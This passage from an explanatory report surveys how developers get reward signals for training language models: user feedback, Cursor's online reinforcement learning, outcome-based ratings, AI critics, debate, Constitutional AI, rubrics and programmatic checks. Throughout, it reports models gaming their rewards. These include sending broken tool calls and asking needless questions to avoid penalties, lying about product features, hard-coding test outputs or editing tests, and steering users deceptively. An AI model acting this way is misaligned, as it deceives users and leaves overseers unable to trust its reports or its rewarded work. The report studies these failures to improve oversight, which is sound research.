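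Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead of lying to them, which is harder to detect.

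The experiment shows that a developer cannot rely on sensible users' ratings to outweigh those of users who reward such behaviour, though it can't show how many real users would do so. The same pattern appeared with larger Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, all of them much weaker than current systems.

### Retraining a coding tool every few hours

Makers of coding tools have a different kind of signal, because a programmer does something with the response straight away. Cursor's Tab model watches a programmer type and suggests the next change, which she can accept by pressing a key. Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

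$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion therefore raises the policy's expected reward only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method's calculation is correct only for suggestions from the current version of the policy, so each update needs new data. Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their responses and makes the next update, in a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. From the same number of requests, users would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

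Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a new version can reach users as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for serious declines in quality. In a user trial, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the evidence for them is also modest because the paper gives no baseline rates or margins of error and the trial comes from the company selling the product.

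The policy also found two ways to avoid penalties, one of which involved tool calls, the requests Composer sends to read files and run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so the policy learned to send one when it was likely to fail at a task. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second problem was harder to define. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is sometimes the right response, just as it is sometimes right for Tab to suggest nothing. But the reward never penalized asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the formula.

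Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the difficult question is whether the reward does capture what users want. In both of their examples it did not, and engineers had to correct the reward.

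### Immediate approval and later benefit

Whether a user's behaviour is a better signal than a rater's opinion depends largely on what the user has learned by the time she gives it. A programmer who keeps an edit after running the code has seen how it runs, which a rater who only reads the edit has not. But a person who leaves a heart on advice about her marriage has not yet tried it, so although she knows her situation better than a rater does, she is also guessing about the result.

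*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two shopping assistants trained with DPO, using another language model to play the customers. One assistant learned from ratings the simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether the product met their needs.

The team then tested both on 200 people whose task was to buy a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding what to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product had the feature. Buyers could then return the product, and the team counted returns as regret. The team scored benefit as −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

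| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, but on average those who used the first would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A developer who looked only at users' satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

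The shop was artificial, the assistants were small models, and participants found out within minutes whether they had chosen well. The experiment is still strong evidence that users' immediate approval can fail to reflect a large difference in how much they benefit. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Votes on real conversations support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Sharma and colleagues took more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had voted on and used an AI classifier to find those that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average conversation. For some kinds of harm, however, the share was below average when the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Some people later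 regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The votes cover whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a more cautious response. Some users may also sincerely want to be told what to do. Returning to paid raters might not solve the problem either. In a separate test, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave higher scores to the responses that carried more of these risks. Paid raters, like users, usually judge a response before its consequences are known.

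Waiting for outcomes gives a better but slower signal. Somebody might take 30 days to discover a security flaw in an edit, and in that time Cursor could release 144 versions of Composer at one every five hours. Simulating outcomes, as in the shopping experiment, avoids the wait. This works best when outcomes are easy to predict, as when a television either has a feature or lacks it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

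If a developer instead follows up with users weeks later, the people who answer will again be a selected group, and those the advice hurt most may have stopped using the product.

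## AI assistance and AI replacements for human raters

Training needs more judgements than people can make, and models' work takes longer to judge as they improve. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience in Python programming, and a typical review took them about 50 minutes. At that pace, reviewing both programs in each of 10,000 pairs would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

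Developers can use AI to help human raters or replace them, and for some tasks an ordinary program can check the response. People are still involved in each approach, but they make fewer individual judgements and write more of the rules.

### A critic that looks for bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code by quoting lines from a program and explaining what is wrong with them. In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get past the check with a folder whose name started the same way.

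The training had four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The team asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.
3. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and optimised CriticGPT against it with PPO.
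4. For each program, a search generated 28 critiques and kept the one with the best reward score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus caught more real problems but also produced more false alarms.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it reported trivial or imaginary problems more often. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, but more than contractors working alone.

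False alarms matter most when serious bugs are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags nine of them and 18 of the other 90. Only a third of its 27 alarms are correct, and a rater who believed them all would wrongly mark down 18 programs.

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater who read the critique substantially lowered the response's rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" responses. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT flagged, and the critiques may also have swayed some raters toward a lower score.

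McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved ratings, which would have been expensive. They warn that AI critics may remove some human biases and add others. A person still decides which criticisms to accept, so the method's value depends on how well that person can reject bad ones.

### Raters who follow the AI too closely

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Association for Computational Linguistics meeting, 2025), using 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five raters labelled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others worked unaided.

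The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when raters worked unaided and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Raters who saw the suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided raters, partly because they had an extra question to answer.

Anchoring also distorts tests of the model. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the unaided labels (1 would mean that it found every correct label and added no wrong ones). The same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, so the increase did not come from better answers. Some of GPT-4's labels may still have been reasonable alternatives, because the themes were open to interpretation.

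The effect of AI assistance seems to depend on what the rater sees. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind that searched the web and judged sentences from Gemini's responses, and they showed different parts of its output to different groups of raters. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning were right about 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% unaided. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved less when the verdict was correct, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

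In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tried two other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans. One showed the AI's three best answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. The table shows how much each kind of help changed raters' accuracy, in percentage points.

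| Help shown to raters | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Task split into smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

Most of this difference doesn't show in the overall scores, which were 62.5% for unaided raters and 61.7% for raters with AI help. Claude Sonnet, the AI that produced the three candidate answers, was right on 65.3% of the items. Aided raters were 7.3 points more accurate than unaided raters on those items and 16.1 points less accurate on the rest, which nearly cancels out. But a developer who already has the AI's answers needs people mainly to correct the wrong ones. Unaided raters were right where Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, compared with about 7% for aided raters. Shi and colleagues caution that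 these are comparisons between groups and don't prove that the help caused the difference.

A warning may not be enough to prevent this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. After researching the AI's answers online, participants became more confident even in the wrong ones.

### Dividing the work by confidence

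An AI can rate the easy cases itself and leave the hard ones to human raters, rather than advise them. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took its most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

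On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending people just those sentences, 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence as well raised it to 91.3%. The team chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences it reports results for, which probably inflates the results slightly.

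The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, after the raters had gained practice, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time. Showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it.

Shi and colleagues had much less success with dividing the work between the AI and the raters. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the AI or only the raters, whichever was more accurate. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted its mistakes. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Claude Sonnet reported higher confidence in the correct one only about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%. A method that works for checking facts on the web therefore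 needs to be tested again before a developer uses it to detect deception.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. This should help the judge if true arguments are easier than false ones to defend against an able opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. People first chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong in half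 of the sessions. Their accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

A score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The study split its 507 judges across five experiments, and the percentages suggest that only about 90 judged these debates. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

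Some other tests with people had similar results, but others did not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers helped people when the AI's own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. Jain and colleagues' raters gained nothing from seeing two opposing fact-checks.

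With AI judges, debate could supply rewards without waiting for human raters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and a second model either endorse the solution or object to it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better when it heard from both models than when it heard only from the first, and it approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the policy for bad work.

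The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

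These experiments used models without debate training. Training may change the result, because debaters rewarded for winning can learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debaters did so even as accuracy in mathematics rose. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training makes a policy exploit its reward less than ordinary training with an AI rater does. In that paper's debates, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies.

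### AI raters with written principles

The best-known method for replacing human raters is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. It works in four steps:

1. The model responds to a prompt that invites harm, criticises its own response in the light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten responses.
2. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt.
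3. An AI rater reads one of the principles and picks the response that fits it better.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and continues with reinforcement learning as usual.

In the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, AI raters judged harmlessness using principles written by people, while people's comparisons of responses still taught the model to be helpful. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves a lot to interpret, and the AI rater's interpretation comes from its earlier training, which may have included human ratings.

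Training on AI comparisons can produce a policy that people like about as much as one trained on human comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this on policies that summarised Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI comparisons over those from the starting policy 71% of the time. For the policy trained on human comparisons, the figure was 73%. But people can judge a short summary fairly well, so an AI rater had little room to do better, and the result doesn't show how AI raters would compare on work that people can't check.

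### What agreement with people shows

Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI raters agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In the InstructGPT project, human raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. These percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different prompts and models, and agreement depends heavily on how hard it is to choose between the responses in each pair, as GPT-4's results in the filtering study described earlier showed.

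AI raters with equally high agreement with a person can also differ widely in accuracy. Suppose a human rater is right on 84% of pairs. If an AI rater agrees with her 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, it must be right on about 94% of pairs. If it agrees with her just as often but makes three-quarters of her mistakes, perhaps because both favour long responses, it is right on only 72%. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs pairs with a known right answer, as in Jain and colleagues' test, where the AI rater was clearly more accurate than individual people.

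Zheng and colleagues found that AI raters can favour a response because of its position in the prompt, because it is long, or because they wrote it themselves. A developer can reduce the position bias by judging each pair twice with the order reversed, since AI comparisons are cheap. The bias toward length is harder to correct, for the same reasons as with people. A rater's preference for its own writing is a particular danger when it judges responses from a closely related model, since training could then reward the policy for sounding like the rater.

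An AI rater that misreads an instruction will repeat the same error in every comparison, whereas some of the errors of 40 contractors would cancel out. Adding a second model helps less than adding people would. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the mistakes of Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's mistakes and those of human raters.

### Rubrics as rewards

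A developer can also replace broad principles with a rubric, often a different one for each prompt. An AI rater decides whether the response meets each requirement, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the response meets requirement *i* and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the weight of that requirement.

Suppose a user has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether to take a painkiller and go to bed. The rubric gives 6 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for explaining why waiting is dangerous, and 2 for plain language. Response A does the first two things but is full of jargon, so it scores 0.8. Response B explains the danger clearly but never mentions an ambulance, so it scores 0.4. If all three requirements had equal weight, both responses would score 0.67, and training would treat them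 as equally good.

Setting the rubric's weights is therefore a consequential human decision, unless a model writes the rubric too. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers trying to make AI ratings more dependable often bring back human experts to design rubrics and select data, and they cite the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as an example. Writing rubrics is a better use of scarce experts than judging one pair of responses at a time, because an AI rater can apply a doctor's rubric for a prompt to every response the model being trained writes to it.

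A policy can still satisfy the list without serving the user. In the example, a response that met all three requirements but recommended a dangerous dose of the painkiller would score 1, because no requirement concerns doses. The policy may also learn wording that leads the AI rater to mark a requirement as met when it isn't. And a rubric can reward a fault directly, as those emphasising supportiveness did in the sycophancy experiment described earlier.

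### Checks that a program can run

For some tasks, a program can check the responses, so the developer doesn't need human or AI raters. The policy writes several responses to a mathematics problem, and the program rewards those whose final answer matches the known one. For software, the program runs a set of tests instead. There is no reward model to exploit, and the check costs almost nothing.

This approach has improved models most in mathematics and programming. Elasky and colleagues write that areas such as creative writing and the design of scientific experiments lag behind because no program can verify the result. Developers can check some features of such work automatically, like whether an essay stays within a word limit, but they then risk rewarding those features at the expense of the ones they can't check.

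A program also checks only what it was written to check. Comparing the final answer with a known one doesn't test the reasoning, so a policy that guesses on four-option questions will be rewarded a quarter of the time. A check can also be too strict. If the stored answer is "1/2" and the program compares text exactly, it will reject "0.5".

In programming, a policy can pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning hard-coded outputs. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts and passes the tests with such a trick in another 3%. Three-quarters of the rewarded attempts then reinforce the trick. If the policy can edit the test files, it could also learn to change the tests.

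Hiding the tests and adding more of them makes such tricks harder. Elasky and colleagues used CodeContests+, a revision of an older set of programming problems. A language model wrote new test cases for it, so that the tests would accept more correct programs and fewer wrong ones. People still choose the problems, decide what counts as a solution, and read a sample of the programs that passed. Reading the programs is the only step likely to reveal a trick nobody thought to test for.

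### Auditing an AI rater

The documents on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra described in the background section don't make clear how much of this work AI raters now do. A developer that relies on AI raters needs people to check them, and the results on anchoring are relevant to how it should set up those checks.

A common procedure is to show a human auditor the AI rater's score and ask her to correct it if she disagrees. The academic blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* objects that someone who sees the AI's score first will not judge independently. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect could be, at least on subjective tasks. Auditors should therefore record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This takes longer than approving a score, but an approval influenced by the AI's score adds little information.

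The choice of responses to audit also matters. Suppose an AI rater gives top marks to a kind of harmful response that makes up one in 1,000 responses. A random sample of 400 will contain no example about two-thirds of the time, and training can then make that kind of response common, as it did with the nonsense in the earlier example. An auditor is more likely to find it among the highest-scoring responses from late in training, when the policy has had time to learn to produce responses that the AI rater wrongly scores highly.
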